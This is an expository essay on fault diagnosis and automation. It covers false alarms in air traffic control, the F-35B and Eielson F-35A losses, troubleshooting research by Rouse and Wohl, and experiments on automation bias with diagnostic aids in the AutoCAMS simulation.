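People respond slowly to an alarm, or ignore it, when it has often been wrong, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. In the experiment in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task that stood in for flying while a cockpit display alerted them to possible conflicts with other aircraft. When the alerts were more often false, the students complied with them less and did better at the tracking task, apparently because they had shifted their attention to it from the alerts. Paying less attention to alerts that seldom deserve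 it is reasonable, so it is hard to prevent by telling people to take alarms seriously.

Evidence from working air traffic controllers is more encouraging. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed radar data around 495 alerts of possible mid-air conflicts. About 45% of the alerts were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they neglected true alerts or responded later. Many had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a closely related analysis of five facilities, also found no link between the false-alert rate and aircraft coming too close together.

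Five facilities is a small sample, and other differences between them may have hidden an effect. But the result makes sense, because controllers are already watching the radar display and can see whether two aircraft are converging without the alert.

The exception was conflicts that were difficult to visualise. In those cases, which controllers could not easily check themselves, they showed more "reliance" on the system (assuming that all is well while an alarm is silent) and less "compliance" with it (acting when an alarm sounds). A soldier who gets a warning about the internal state of a tracker is usually in the same position, so the reassuring overall result probably does not carry over to fault diagnosis.

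Estimates of the false-alarm rate also depend on what researchers count. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en route facilities were nuisances, based on how long the alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. A nuisance alert can be technically correct, for instance if the controller has already dealt with the conflict, so the 62% and the 45% do not measure quite the same thing.

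Some systems are far worse. For *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months of air traffic control over West Africa and judged 313 of them false. A controller who ignored every alert would have been right more than 99% of the time but would have missed both real alerts. The paper warns that controllers may also come to disregard other alarms that use the same sound. This is a plausible concern about layered systems, though a count of false alerts can't show that controllers did disregard other alarms.

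People can also react to false alarms by turning off some of the automation, as the captain of the USS John S. McCain did before the collision.

### The F-35B lost in South Carolina

On 17 September 2023, a Marine Corps instructor pilot ejected from an F-35B fighter near Charleston, South Carolina, and the aircraft flew on for more than 11 minutes. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the F-35 Mishap* (2024) describes what he saw and what the flight recorder captured.

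The F-35B is the version of the fighter that can land vertically. Pilots normally read flight information from a display inside the helmet visor and from a large touch screen. A small standby display just below the touch screen is a separate unit with an independent source of attitude data. The pilot had 2,822.1 flying hours and long experience of the AV-8B Harrier, but only 32.4 hours in the F-35B.

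The pilot was approaching Charleston on instruments, in cloud and rain. To prepare for a slow landing, he had switched the aircraft from its conventional mode to its short take-off and vertical landing mode, and it finished converting at 13:31:02. At 13:32:05, an electrical event knocked out both main radios, the transponder that identifies the aircraft to controllers, and two navigation aids, according to the Marine Corps summary by Graham (2024), *2nd Marine Aircraft Wing releases command investigation into F-35B Lightning II mishap*. The Marine Corps has withheld the manufacturer's detailed findings about what caused the event.

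The pilot remembered cautions about the flight controls, the cooling of the electronics, the air-data sensors and the inertial navigation system, and an earlier one that he thought was about the engine. The F-35 colour-codes messages by importance as warnings, cautions or advisories. The colours help a pilot decide what to deal with first, but they do not show that one electrical event caused most of the messages.

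His displays were failing as well. By his account, the helmet display went dark, then came back showing many cautions. He had practised similar emergencies in the simulator, so he continued the approach. When the display went dark again, he decided to abandon the landing and began to climb away using the standby display. He raised the landing gear at 13:32:26 and commanded the aircraft to convert back to conventional mode. He then found he could not reach the tower or his wingman. The helmet display returned with more cautions, he shifted his attention back to it, and it failed a third time. The touch screen had also failed during each outage.

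The aircraft also did not seem to be responding to his command to convert. Under the flight manual, an F-35B is out of control when it "fails to respond properly to pilot inputs", and a pilot whose aircraft is out of control below 6,000 feet must eject. He was at about 1,900 feet, in cloud, and did not know which instruments to trust. He ejected 41 seconds after the electrical event, at 13:32:46. The aircraft finished converting five seconds later.

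The aircraft then climbed to more than 9,000 feet, because its flight-control system kept it stable with nobody aboard. It flew for 11 minutes and 21 seconds before crashing about 64 nautical miles from the airfield. Controllers struggled to follow it without a transponder signal, and searchers did not find the wreckage until the next afternoon.

The investigating officer attributed the loss to pilot error. He found that the pilot, in "extremely challenging cognitive and flight conditions", had wrongly judged the aircraft to be out of control and ejected while it could still fly. The standby display was accurate and the backup radio was at least partly working. But the officer also wrote that the pilot had followed an appropriate procedure for the emergency he believed he had, and that the manual's definition of "out of control" was too broad and had contributed to the loss. He proposed limiting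 it to aircraft that fail to respond in pitch, roll or yaw, since separate procedures cover a conversion that gets stuck. He recommended no punishment.

"Pilot error" accurately describes the diagnosis but explains little. The best argument for it is that the pilot had a working display in front of him and had already used it to start the climb. If he had kept using it, he would probably have seen that the aircraft was still flying normally. But that meant trusting the smallest of his three displays while cautions about air data and navigation gave him some reason to doubt them all. The helmet display may also have done more harm by coming back than by staying dark, because each recovery drew his attention away from the display that worked. The investigating officer listed the head movements between displays, the broken instrument scan and the rapid cautions with their sounds among the likely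 causes of his disorientation.

The backup radio was of limited use because pilots usually change its frequency on the touch screen, which had failed. The aircraft has knobs for the same purpose, but the investigating officer called them "notoriously unreliable", and its voice control had not worked since an earlier software update. A backup that depends on the main equipment for some of its functions is vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which one fault impairs both.

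Some of the timing is uncertain because the pilot recalled the first outage coming shortly after the conversion, perhaps before the recorded electrical event, and the F-35's crash recorder does not store cockpit sound. He may have had somewhat more than 41 seconds, but not much more than a minute and a half. The crew of Flight 006 had over three minutes in clear air and also failed to work out what was happening. The investigating officer asked the squadron to consider more training on the standby display and backup radio, which seems sensible for pilots with so few hours on the aircraft.

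### Built-in test and "no fault found"

Cockpit cautions are meant for the pilot, while technicians work from the results of built-in test, the automatic self-checks that equipment uses to report its own faults. Health codes also figure in the loss of the F-35A at Eielson. A false alarm on the ground rarely endangers anyone directly, but a technician has to investigate it and may replace a part that works.

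The F-35's automatic fault diagnosis has produced a great many false alarms. The Spokesman-Review, in an account of a Pentagon test report, put the rate at one an hour, against a requirement of one in 50 hours. The figure appears to come from the test office's February 2024 report on six years of combat testing. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, obtained a redacted copy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024). The test office has not given an updated rate in its two annual reports on the aircraft since then, so the rate may have changed.

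Suppose an aircraft develops one real fault every ten hours and the system detects each one. At the required false-alarm rate, five out of six fault reports a technician receives would be genuine, compared with only one in 11 at one false alarm an hour.

Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, replied that almost 90% of the aircraft's components perform better than required. Even if true, that figure describes how often parts break, not whether the diagnostics identify the broken one. The Project On Government Oversight's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* notes that the aircraft met only one of its requirements for availability, reliability and maintainability in operational testing.

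Maintenance shops label a part "no fault found" when a technician removes it as faulty but it passes its tests at the repair site. The test office DOT&E confirms in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, covering fiscal year 2024, that this happens with F-35 parts, and lists incorrect aircraft diagnostics, training problems and maintainers' mistakes among the causes. It does not estimate how many removals are unnecessary. Each unnecessary removal takes a good part out of circulation while the repair shop tests it, and DOT&E thinks a larger pool of spares would do more than anything else in the near term to keep F-35s available.

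Correcting a critical failure also takes nearly twice the permitted time or more, with little improvement since 2015. Poor diagnostics may be part of the reason, but the repair times also include the time stealth coatings take to cure, and DOT&E does not separate the two causes. In 2023, however, the F-35A met its requirement for flying hours between part removals.

A part that passes its tests may still be faulty. The engine on Flight 006 had lost thrust at high altitude on 15 February 1985 and again on 18 February. After the second incident, mechanics replaced several components, ran the engine on the ground and logged the result as normal. The next day it failed again. Investigators later put the engine in a test cell, took the fuel control apart and found that it was worn. The wear mattered only when the engine had to speed up in thin air while supplying air to the cabin, conditions that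 a ground run did not reproduce.

Other F-35 faults leave too little evidence. The aircraft's mission systems, which include its sensors and weapons computers, sometimes become unstable, and the pilot has to reset them in flight. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, covering fiscal year 2025, the maintenance software cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended not to report them. In its previous report, DOT&E explained that entering resets by hand is cumbersome and that service policy relies on an automated process the software doesn't have. Only the contractor's field engineers have tools that can find the resets.

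A reset therefore hides the fault much as an autopilot does, except that the pilot makes the correction. The system works again, the reliability statistics do not change, and the technician has no record of when the fault occurred or what else was happening. New software introduces more of these faults. In fiscal 2025, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on one new version, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E has recommended every year since its 2022 report that the aircraft detect and record resets automatically.

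## How people trace a fault, and the F-35 lost at Eielson

A technician who has no record of a fault has to search for it. As in any diagnosis, the technician starts with a list of possible causes and uses each observation or test to rule some of them out. A longer list makes the search slower, and the search fails if the true cause was never on the list.

People also look for faults for different purposes. Rasmussen (1991), in *Diagnostic reasoning in action*, compares diagnosis in process plants, technical maintenance and medicine. A maintenance technician has to find the root cause to repair it, while a plant operator diagnoses a disturbance to control it. A pilot in trouble is much like the plant operator, and can often leave the broken part for someone else to find.

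### Following the structure or matching the symptoms

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, distinguished two strategies for tracing a fault. In topographic search, a person follows the structure of the system and checks at each point whether the output is normal. In symptomatic search, the person compares the whole pattern of symptoms with the patterns that known faults produce and picks the best match.

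Suppose every track disappears from the operator's screen in the example air-defence stack. A technician using topographic search might check that the radar is producing detections, then that the tracker is producing tracks, and continue until they find a function that receives good data but outputs nothing. A technician using symptomatic search might remember that a loose network cable emptied the screen last winter, and check the cable first.

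Matching symptoms is much faster when the fault is familiar, but it is little use for a fault nobody has seen before and can mislead when two faults look alike. Following the structure works for unfamiliar faults if the technician understands the structure accurately. Automation layers interfere with both strategies, because different faults lower down may produce the same warning at the top, and part of the structure is now software, which a technician can't probe with a meter.

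In practice people both match symptoms and follow the system's structure. In *Human Pattern Recognition and Information Seeking in Simulated Fault Diagnosis Tasks* (Hunt, 1981), 34 people solved an average of 160 simulated faults each over ten weeks. Some problems were abstract networks and others represented particular equipment. Hunt then built a computer model of the participants from rules of thumb of both kinds. The model chose among the rules by how easily a person would recall them, whether they applied, and how useful and simple they were. It reproduced half of the participants' actions exactly and used the same rules as they did about 70% of the time. This is a fairly good match, although a different model might have predicted the same actions.

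### The smallest number of tests

Suppose a system has 64 parts in a line, exactly one is faulty, and a technician can check the signal between any two neighbours. A good signal at the midpoint means the fault is in the last 32 parts, and a bad one means it is in the first 32. Each further test halves the number of parts that could be faulty, so six tests are enough, because 2⁶ = 64. Checking the parts one by one would take about 32 tests on average.

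In general, k yes-or-no tests can distinguish at most 2ᵏ possibilities. To tell N possibilities apart, the technician needs

k ≥ log₂ N

If two parts are faulty, there are 64 × 63/2 = 2,016 possible pairs. Ten tests can distinguish only 1,024 possibilities, so the technician needs at least 11.

| What the technician knows about the 64 parts | Possibilities | Fewest tests |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is faulty | 64 | 6 |
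| Exactly two are faulty | 2,016 | 11 |
| Either one or two are faulty | 2,080 | 12 |
| Exactly three are faulty | 41,664 | 16 |

Technicians rarely know how many faults there are, and they usually start by assuming one. If two parts in a line are faulty, the signal goes bad at the first and stays bad after it, whether or not a later part works. The technician will probably replace the first faulty part, find that the system still does not work, and have to start again. A technician who is sure there was only one fault may suspect the replacement part rather than a second fault.

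Real tests also differ in how long they take and how many possible causes they can rule out. Simpson and Sheppard (1991) note that finding the best sequence of diagnostic tests is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Developers of diagnostic tools therefore use rules of thumb, as people do when they trace faults themselves.

The advantage of matching symptoms is that a good guess can beat the halving strategy. If experience suggests a 90% chance that one part is faulty, and the other 63 parts share the remaining 10%, checking the likely part first takes an average of about 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.6 tests. A wrong guess adds only one test, provided the technician then abandons it.

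### Rouse's troubleshooting experiments

In *Human problem solving performance in a fault diagnosis task*, the engineer William Rouse (1978) asked people to find faults in networks drawn on a screen. The larger the network, the further their performance fell below the optimum. When Rouse forced the pace, their strategies were closer to brute force than when they could take their time. They made far fewer mistaken diagnoses when a computer did the bookkeeping for them.

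The last result suggests that much of the difficulty was in remembering what the tests had already shown. Hunt, who worked in Rouse's research programme, found that computer help on the abstract networks also reduced errors on the simulated equipment, so people may also have learned a better method from it. The programme eventually included ten experiments, according to Georgia Institute of Technology's *Human Problem Solving Performance in Fault Diagnosis Tasks* (1982).

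Kim, Yoon and Choi (1997), in *A Symptom Bookkeeping Aiding for Fault Diagnosis in Dynamic Systems*, found that symptoms that disappear add to a person's memory load and limit the diagnostic strategies they can use. Keeping a record of the symptoms for them helped.

The US Army paid for some of this work because its mechanics often replaced the wrong part. Knerr, Simutis and Johnson (1979), in *Computer-Based Simulations for Maintenance Training*, describe a year of records from a brigade-sized unit that used the M551, a light armoured vehicle. Of the selected items the unit sent for repair, 42% were working. The repair shop took an average of 1.5 hours to find that an item had no fault, 0.8 hours less than it took to repair a faulty one. These needless removals accounted for 30% of the equipment's downtime. Training was probably not the only reason, since Knerr and colleagues also mention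 pressure from commanders and staff turnover.

Army courses at the time mostly taught step-by-step procedures for one piece of equipment. Practice on Rouse's abstract networks improved people's later performance on simulated equipment, which suggests that some diagnostic skill is general. But teaching theory does not seem to provide it. Jones (2020), in *Lower Level Repair Can Easily Fail Due to High Complexity*, summarises research in which teaching people theoretical principles helped them answer questions about theory but not find faults. The same research found that troubleshooters struggled with feedback loops. A bad signal in a loop travels back round to the part it came from, so every part in the loop can look faulty.

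### Wohl's model of repair time

In these experiments somebody chose each fault and knew the answer. Joseph Wohl, an analyst at the research organisation MITRE, looked at several thousand real repairs of 1960s electronics. He described repair times with a Weibull distribution, in which the share of repairs finished by time t is

F(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/τ)ᵇ)

Here τ sets the time scale and b sets the shape. If b is 1, a technician's chance of finishing in the next minute is the same however long the job has already taken. If b is less than 1, the chance falls as the job goes on.

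In laboratory tests, where experimenters had planted the faults, b was close to 1. In the field, it was close to 1 for roughly the first hour and then dropped to about 0.5. When b is 0.5, a technician four hours into a repair is half as likely to finish in the next minute as one who is an hour in. In a typical set of field data that Jones reproduces, technicians finished 54% of repairs within an hour and 92% within ten hours, and the rest could take much longer.

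*Army Electronic Equipment Support Options* (Nauta and Bragg, 1981), a study for the Pentagon, interprets the data as two separate processes. Technicians completed 63% to 80% of the repairs within about two hours, with the help of self-tests, troubleshooting aids and replaceable modules. The remaining faults had escaped those aids. Wohl found the same long tail of slow repairs for almost all complex electronics in the field. The exception was highly modular aircraft electronics that technicians repaired on the flight line, where they could swap whole units.

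To explain the tail, Wohl assumed that each test takes longer than the one before. The nth test takes

tₙ = t₀/aⁿ⁻¹

where t₀ is the length of the first test and a is a number no greater than 1. This is plausible because technicians start with the easiest tests on the most accessible parts, and the accumulated results then become harder to interpret. The laboratory data fitted a = 1, which means no slowing down. In the field, a was between 0.85 and 0.90, with an average of 0.867. If the first test takes 20 minutes, the tenth then takes about 72 minutes, and all ten take nearly seven hours.

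Wohl measured complexity by an index I, the average number of parts directly connected to any one part. His model predicts an infinite average repair time if

I > 1/(1 − a)

which works out at about 7.5 connections for the average value of a.

A simplified version shows where this limit comes from. Suppose each test has a 1 in I chance of finding the fault. The chance of needing an nth test is then ((I − 1)/I)ⁿ⁻¹, while the length of that test grows as 1/aⁿ⁻¹. The average repair time is

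t₀(1 + r + r² + r³ + …), where r = (I − 1)/(aI)

If r is less than 1, this adds up to t₀/(1 − r). If r is 1 or more, the tests get longer at least as fast as the need for them shrinks, and the sum grows without limit. Wohl's own equation is more complicated but breaks down at the same point.

Even beyond the limit, most repairs would still end, but a few would last so long that they dominated the average. Wohl (1983), in *Cognitive capability versus system complexity in electronic maintenance*, concludes that once the connections exceed normal human cognitive limits, some failures will be impossible to diagnose.

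Adding a monitor can move a system towards this limit. Suppose 20 parts have an average of 6 connections each, and engineers add a monitor that connects to all of them. Each part gains a connection and the monitor has 20, so the average rises to (120 + 40)/21, or about 7.6. By Wohl's measure, the monitor would make some faults undiagnosable. But the index gives every connection equal weight, and a wire that only reports a part's condition may make faults easier to find.

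The figure of 7.5 is not precise enough to design by. Wohl fitted the equation by eye to nine sets of field data and three from laboratories. All of the field equipment had an index between 5 and 7.5, so the data do not show what happens above the limit. Wohl connected the limit with the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. But the number of parts connected to a circuit board is not the number of things a technician has to keep in mind, so the similarity could easily be a coincidence. The long tail is much better supported, since it appears directly in the repair times.

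Jones, who diagnosed faults in missile electronics in the 1960s, explains why some faults take so long to find. A broken part usually makes a system simpler, because it removes something. But a splash of solder, spilled coffee or a loose ground wire can add a connection that isn't on any diagram. Someone following the diagram is then working from an inaccurate description of the system.

Nauta and Bragg describe such difficulties with the Improved HAWK, an air-defence missile system. Its built-in test equipment did not work as well as expected, and technicians removed several units to correct a single malfunction. The repair shop's test equipment could not fully reproduce conditions in the missile system. The shop spent about a quarter of its productive hours on the extra work, and many of the units it returned failed again and came back.

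### Fixation on a first explanation

Fixation is the tendency to keep a first explanation after evidence contradicts it. According to Jones's summary, Rouse's research found that people have considerable difficulty accepting and using information that conflicts with their working theory. The crew of the USS John S. McCain had this difficulty when they kept looking for a steering failure even though the rudder indicator was reading correctly.

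Suppose a crew thinks explanation A is 80% likely and explanation B is 20% likely, then notices a symptom that is ten times as likely under B as under A. The odds of A against B should fall from 4:1 to 4:10, which makes A about 29% likely. A crew that dismisses the symptom as a side effect of A will remain about 80% sure of A.

Starting with the most likely explanation is usually sensible, and many odd readings are side effects, so people who have fixated on a wrong explanation find it hard to notice. Bringing in more people may not help, because newcomers usually first hear the explanation everyone else already accepts.

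### The flight of 28 January 2025

The F-35A that crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska had flown for nearly an hour and a half, and its pilot had expert help for much of that time. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Contaminated Hydraulic Fluid, Ice Led to Fiery F-35 Crash in Alaska* gives a timeline based on the accident board's report, which Pacific Air Forces released in August 2025.

The pilot had 555 hours in the F-35 and nearly 1,700 in the A-10 attack aircraft. He taxied out at about 10:42, when it was around 0°F (−18°C), then waited 40 minutes while the pilots of five other aircraft dealt with minor problems. The hydraulic fluid in his nose landing gear contained water, which froze. After take-off at 11:22, the nose gear did not retract properly. When he lowered it again, it did not extend fully, and the wheel pointed to the left.

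The pilot and his wingman circled at 9,500 feet for about 50 minutes. The flying supervisor in the control tower arranged a conference call with five engineers from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. When several checklists did not solve the problem, the group decided on a touch-and-go, in which an aircraft lands briefly and takes off again. They hoped contact with the runway would straighten the wheel, because landing on a crooked one might make the aircraft roll over or run off the runway.

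The first touch-and-go, at 12:18, did not straighten the wheel, and afterwards ice stopped the right main landing gear from extending fully. Codes for the main-gear sensors appeared, but the people on the call stayed focused on the nose gear. They suggested a second touch-and-go at a higher speed, which the pilot made at 12:48. After that, the left main gear also did not extend fully.

Landing gear struts compress under the aircraft's weight on the ground and extend in flight. "Weight-on-wheels" sensors use this difference to indicate whether the aircraft is on the ground. Ice kept both main struts from fully extending, so all the valid sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground, according to the 354th Fighter Wing's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report Released for Eielson F-35 Crash*. The flight-control software therefore switched to its on-ground control law while the aircraft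 was flying at more than 250 miles per hour.

The aircraft began to oscillate and did not respond properly to the controls. The pilot ejected 372 feet above the runway and suffered minor injuries. The empty aircraft climbed to 3,205 feet, stalled and crashed, a loss of $196.5 million.

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the main-gear sensors were broken. They correctly detected that the struts were short, but the software interpreted this incorrectly. Voting among sensors does not help when the same ice affects them all.

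### Who held each clue

Enough information existed during the flight to show that another touch-and-go was dangerous, but it was scattered.

| Clue | Who had it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Water in the hydraulic fluid | Nobody on the call, as far as the accounts show | Investigators found it after the crash |
| A nose wheel pointing left | The pilot and the people on the call | It became the problem they were trying to solve |
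| Main-gear sensor codes after the first touch-and-go | Staff at Eielson, and possibly the engineers | The discussion stayed on the nose gear |
| A flight-control advisory | The pilot | It had no matching health code, and the checklist did not list all its causes |
| A warning about these sensor faults in cold weather | Lockheed Martin and readers of its April 2024 newsletter | Nobody on the call consulted it |

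A health code identifies a specific fault, but an advisory can have any of several causes. Without a matching code, the pilot could not tell from the advisory alone what had triggered it. Because the checklist was incomplete, he could have followed it correctly and still not found the cause.

The engineers and the staff at Eielson remembered differently which codes Eielson had passed on, so it is unclear how much fixation can explain. If the engineers heard the main-gear codes and kept discussing the nose wheel, they probably treated important evidence as a side issue. If they never heard the codes, they reasoned sensibly from incomplete information, and communication failed. Either way, the staff at Eielson had the codes, but they may have been relying on the engineers to say which ones mattered.

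The newsletter was the most useful clue because it linked the sensor codes to loss of control. It warned that faults in the weight-on-wheels sensors could make the aircraft hard to control, particularly in extreme cold. The board thought people on the call who knew this could have advised a full-stop landing or a controlled ejection instead of the second touch-and-go.

This criticism seems fair, since the call included five of the manufacturer's own engineers and they had half an hour between the two touchdowns. But it relies partly on hindsight. A newsletter about weight-on-wheels sensors is an obvious thing to look up after the crash, but a group trying to straighten a nose wheel had less reason to think of it. Someone would first have had to decide that the main-gear codes were important.

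The group may also have considered too few possible causes. A landing-gear specialist would normally treat the three struts as separate parts, so that trouble in all of them would mean three faults. But the contaminated fluid gave them a common weakness, much like the stray connections Jones describes, which link parts that look independent on a diagram.

The attempted repair also changed the system. Landing compresses the main struts, and ice could then keep them from extending again. The first touch-and-go was a reasonable test if only the nose gear was faulty. But it probably helped cause the second problem, and repeating it at a higher speed made that problem worse. Technicians on the ground can usually undo a bad test, but the pilot had no way to thaw the struts.

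The group needed only to recognise that the main-gear sensors had become unreliable and that the control law depended on them. It did not need to find the water. Working back through the flight-control system from the question "what could make this aircraft uncontrollable?" would have led to those sensors. The group started instead from the visible symptom, the crooked wheel, which led them to the nose gear.

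### Automation, maintenance and the crew's decisions

The board named the contaminated fluid as the cause. The fluid was about 30% water, and it froze in the nose gear and the main struts. Fluid from the supply barrel and the cart that mechanics used to service the aircraft also contained more than twice the permitted level of particles.

The maintenance squadron was short-staffed and had no dedicated manager for hazardous materials. It kept the barrels unlocked, and nobody supervised mechanics when they serviced the cart. The pump on top of the barrels lacked thread sealer, which could have let water in. Records of which equipment the mechanics had used, and when, were incomplete. The board wrote that these lapses showed "an overall lack of discipline".

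Water in the fluid explains why the landing gear froze, and clean fluid would almost certainly have prevented the accident. The water had time to freeze during the 40-minute wait in the cold before take-off. Like the worn fuel control on China Airlines Flight 006, the contamination could go unnoticed until the right conditions arose.

Contaminated fluid explains the frozen landing gear, but the aircraft became uncontrollable in flight because the flight-control software treated the sensors' indication as proof that the aircraft had landed, and changed how it responded to the pilot. The same kind of control inputs the pilot had made before now had different effects. This was a mode confusion in which the software registered the wrong state for the aircraft and the people also misunderstood the situation.

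The 2024 newsletter strengthens the case that the design was partly to blame. Lockheed Martin had warned about sensor faults in cold weather months before anyone found water in this aircraft's fluid. Stricter maintenance would remove one cause of such faults, but the software would still depend on the sensors just as much. However, an aircraft needs different control laws on the ground and in the air, and some automatic function has to choose between them. The accident is an argument for making that choice more carefully rather than for removing the function.

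The layers also made diagnosis harder. The pilot saw a landing-gear problem and a flight-control advisory, and nothing on the display linked them. In an aircraft with mechanical controls, a strut that would not extend could not have changed how the stick worked, so a crew could safely have treated the two as separate problems. The people on the call seem to have treated them as separate too. They had more time than any of the crews in the earlier accidents, so time pressure does not convincingly explain why they did so.

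The board credited the pilot, his wingman, the engineers and the supervisors for how they handled an unforeseen problem, though it thought they had missed a better option, a full-stop landing. Some of the evidence on whether that would have been better comes from another F-35 at the same base.

On 6 February, nine days after the crash, contaminated fluid froze in that aircraft too, and its landing gear would not fully retract or extend. The nose wheel again pointed left, but the pilot did not notice and landed without incident. Air & Space Forces Magazine concludes that the first pilot could also have landed safely. One successful landing makes that more likely, but it doesn't show how great the risk was, since the angle of the wheel, the landing speed or the state of the runway might have been different. The second pilot, unaware that the wheel was crooked, also had no decision to make about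 it.

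## Adding an automated fault-finder

A program that compared the main-gear sensor codes with Lockheed Martin's newsletters might have warned the people on the Eielson call. An automated fault-finder can keep track of every symptom and test result and compare them with thousands of known faults in a second. But it also adds another layer of automation. It often relies on the same sensors as the equipment it diagnoses, and the operator has to decide whether to believe it.

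### The AutoCAMS task

Some of the most detailed evidence on how people use such an aid comes from AutoCAMS, a simulation in which one person supervises a spacecraft's life-support system. The system normally keeps the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits automatically. When a valve leaks or a sensor fails, a master alarm comes on. The operator has to identify the fault and choose the matching repair from a menu, then control the affected subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. If the operator chooses the wrong repair, the alarm stays on and the manual work continues. The operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click an icon whenever one appears.

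Each instrument reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it, then appears for ten seconds. This lets researchers see which readings the operator checked before accepting a diagnosis. The simplest faults take two readings to confirm. The hardest also take two control actions, because the operator has to see how the system responds to tell similar faults apart.

*Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) compared three levels of aid on this kind of task. The low-level aid was a computerised guide to finding the fault. The medium-level aid diagnosed the fault and advised on recovery, and the high-level aid also carried out the recovery unless the operator vetoed it. Automation made diagnosis faster and more accurate, and reduced workload.

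In 10% of the trials the aid failed completely. Diagnosis then slowed down more for people with the medium-level aid than for those with the most automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect. Lorenz and colleagues' explanation is that people with the most automation did not have to carry out the recovery, so while the aid was working they used the time to investigate the faults themselves.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, doubt that this result is clear-cut. The high-level aid always waited a fixed time for a veto, so its users gained nothing by accepting a diagnosis quickly. People also improved a great deal with practice. And an aid that stops working is easier to deal with than one that gives a wrong answer, as the dispute over the nuclear control-room experiment showed.

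### When the diagnosis was wrong

Manzey and colleagues directly tested how people respond when a diagnostic aid is wrong. They trained 56 engineering students to diagnose the faults by hand and divided them into four groups of 14. Each student then worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. In the three middle blocks, three of the groups had an aid, which diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed an extra one. The experimenters had warned these groups that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

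| What the aid did | Average time to identify a fault | People who got the extra fault wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed the fault | 28.3 s | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosed it and listed what to do | 28.5 s | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosed it and did the work once the operator confirmed | 20.9 s | 5 of 14 |
| No aid | Slower than with any of the aids | 1 of 14 |

When the aid was right, its users diagnosed nearly every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for the group without one. When it was wrong, 18 of the 42 users followed it. Since 13 of the 14 people without an aid identified the same fault correctly, most of those 18 could probably have done so without the aid.

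Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking, or to miss what the automation does not report. In AutoCAMS, an operator makes a commission error by ordering the wrong repair because the aid recommended it, and an omission error by overlooking a fault because the aid did not raise an alarm.

Following the aid can be reasonable. Over the 19 faults in the middle blocks, a person without an aid would make about 1.7 wrong diagnoses on average, and a person with one about 0.4. On these figures, an aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before people made fewer mistakes without it. This rough calculation probably understates the aid's value, because people would become more careful if it were wrong that often. However, the calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. An aid that handles routine faults well but misleads people about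 a rare and dangerous one could do more harm than good.

Pilots showed a similar pattern in a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder, described by Manzey and colleagues, in which they had to work out whether ice had formed on the wings or the tail. An accurate aid produced more correct decisions than no aid, and an inaccurate one produced fewer, even though the pilots could feel that the aircraft was not behaving as the aid indicated. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended an action. A later experiment on command-and-control decisions gave similar results. Manzey and colleagues found no such difference between their three aids, but with 14 people per group, a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

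### Looking without seeing

Of the 18 AutoCAMS participants who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The usual explanation for a commission error, that the person did not bother to check, therefore fits only some of them.

People who caught the aid's mistake slowed down when the readings did not match its diagnosis. Those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, which suggests that they kept checking the readings without taking in what they saw.

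Manzey and colleagues tested this idea in a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each person had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked what the readings had been. Eleven people had accepted it, and six of these had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow had been much too low. Only one person knew what all the readings showed and followed the aid anyway. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had similar memory gaps.

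Five people are too few to show how common this is, but it is a serious problem for any procedure that counts clicks or signatures as proof of checking. A record of which screens a technician opened would have made 11 of the 18 people in the first experiment look diligent.

Users also checked less thoroughly when checking took more effort. In the first experiment, while the aid was still right, its users opened 98% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults but completed only 91% of the necessary checks for the hardest ones. The drop came mainly from people with the most automated aid, who tended to skip the control actions needed to distinguish between two similar faults. They had got used to leaving that kind of work to the aid. By contrast, Lorenz and colleagues had found that people with the most automated aid investigated more, so the effect of automating the repair may depend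 on whether a quick confirmation saves the operator any time.

### What experience of errors changed

In the second experiment, half the participants saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and the others saw only correct ones until the end. Seeing the early error made people much more careful. When the aid was wrong at the end, 4.5% of those who had seen the early error followed it (2 of 44), compared with 20% of the others (9 of 44).

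A longer run of correct diagnoses did not clearly make people more likely to follow a wrong one. Among people who had seen no error, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The difference is small enough to be chance. It doesn't support the idea that each success makes people a little more careless, although a two-hour session can't show what happens over months.

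People's stated trust in the aid did not match their behavior. After an early error, their stated trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They still kept checking almost everything, opening 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for people who had not seen an error. A commander who asked operators how much they trusted an aid would learn little about how carefully they were checking it.

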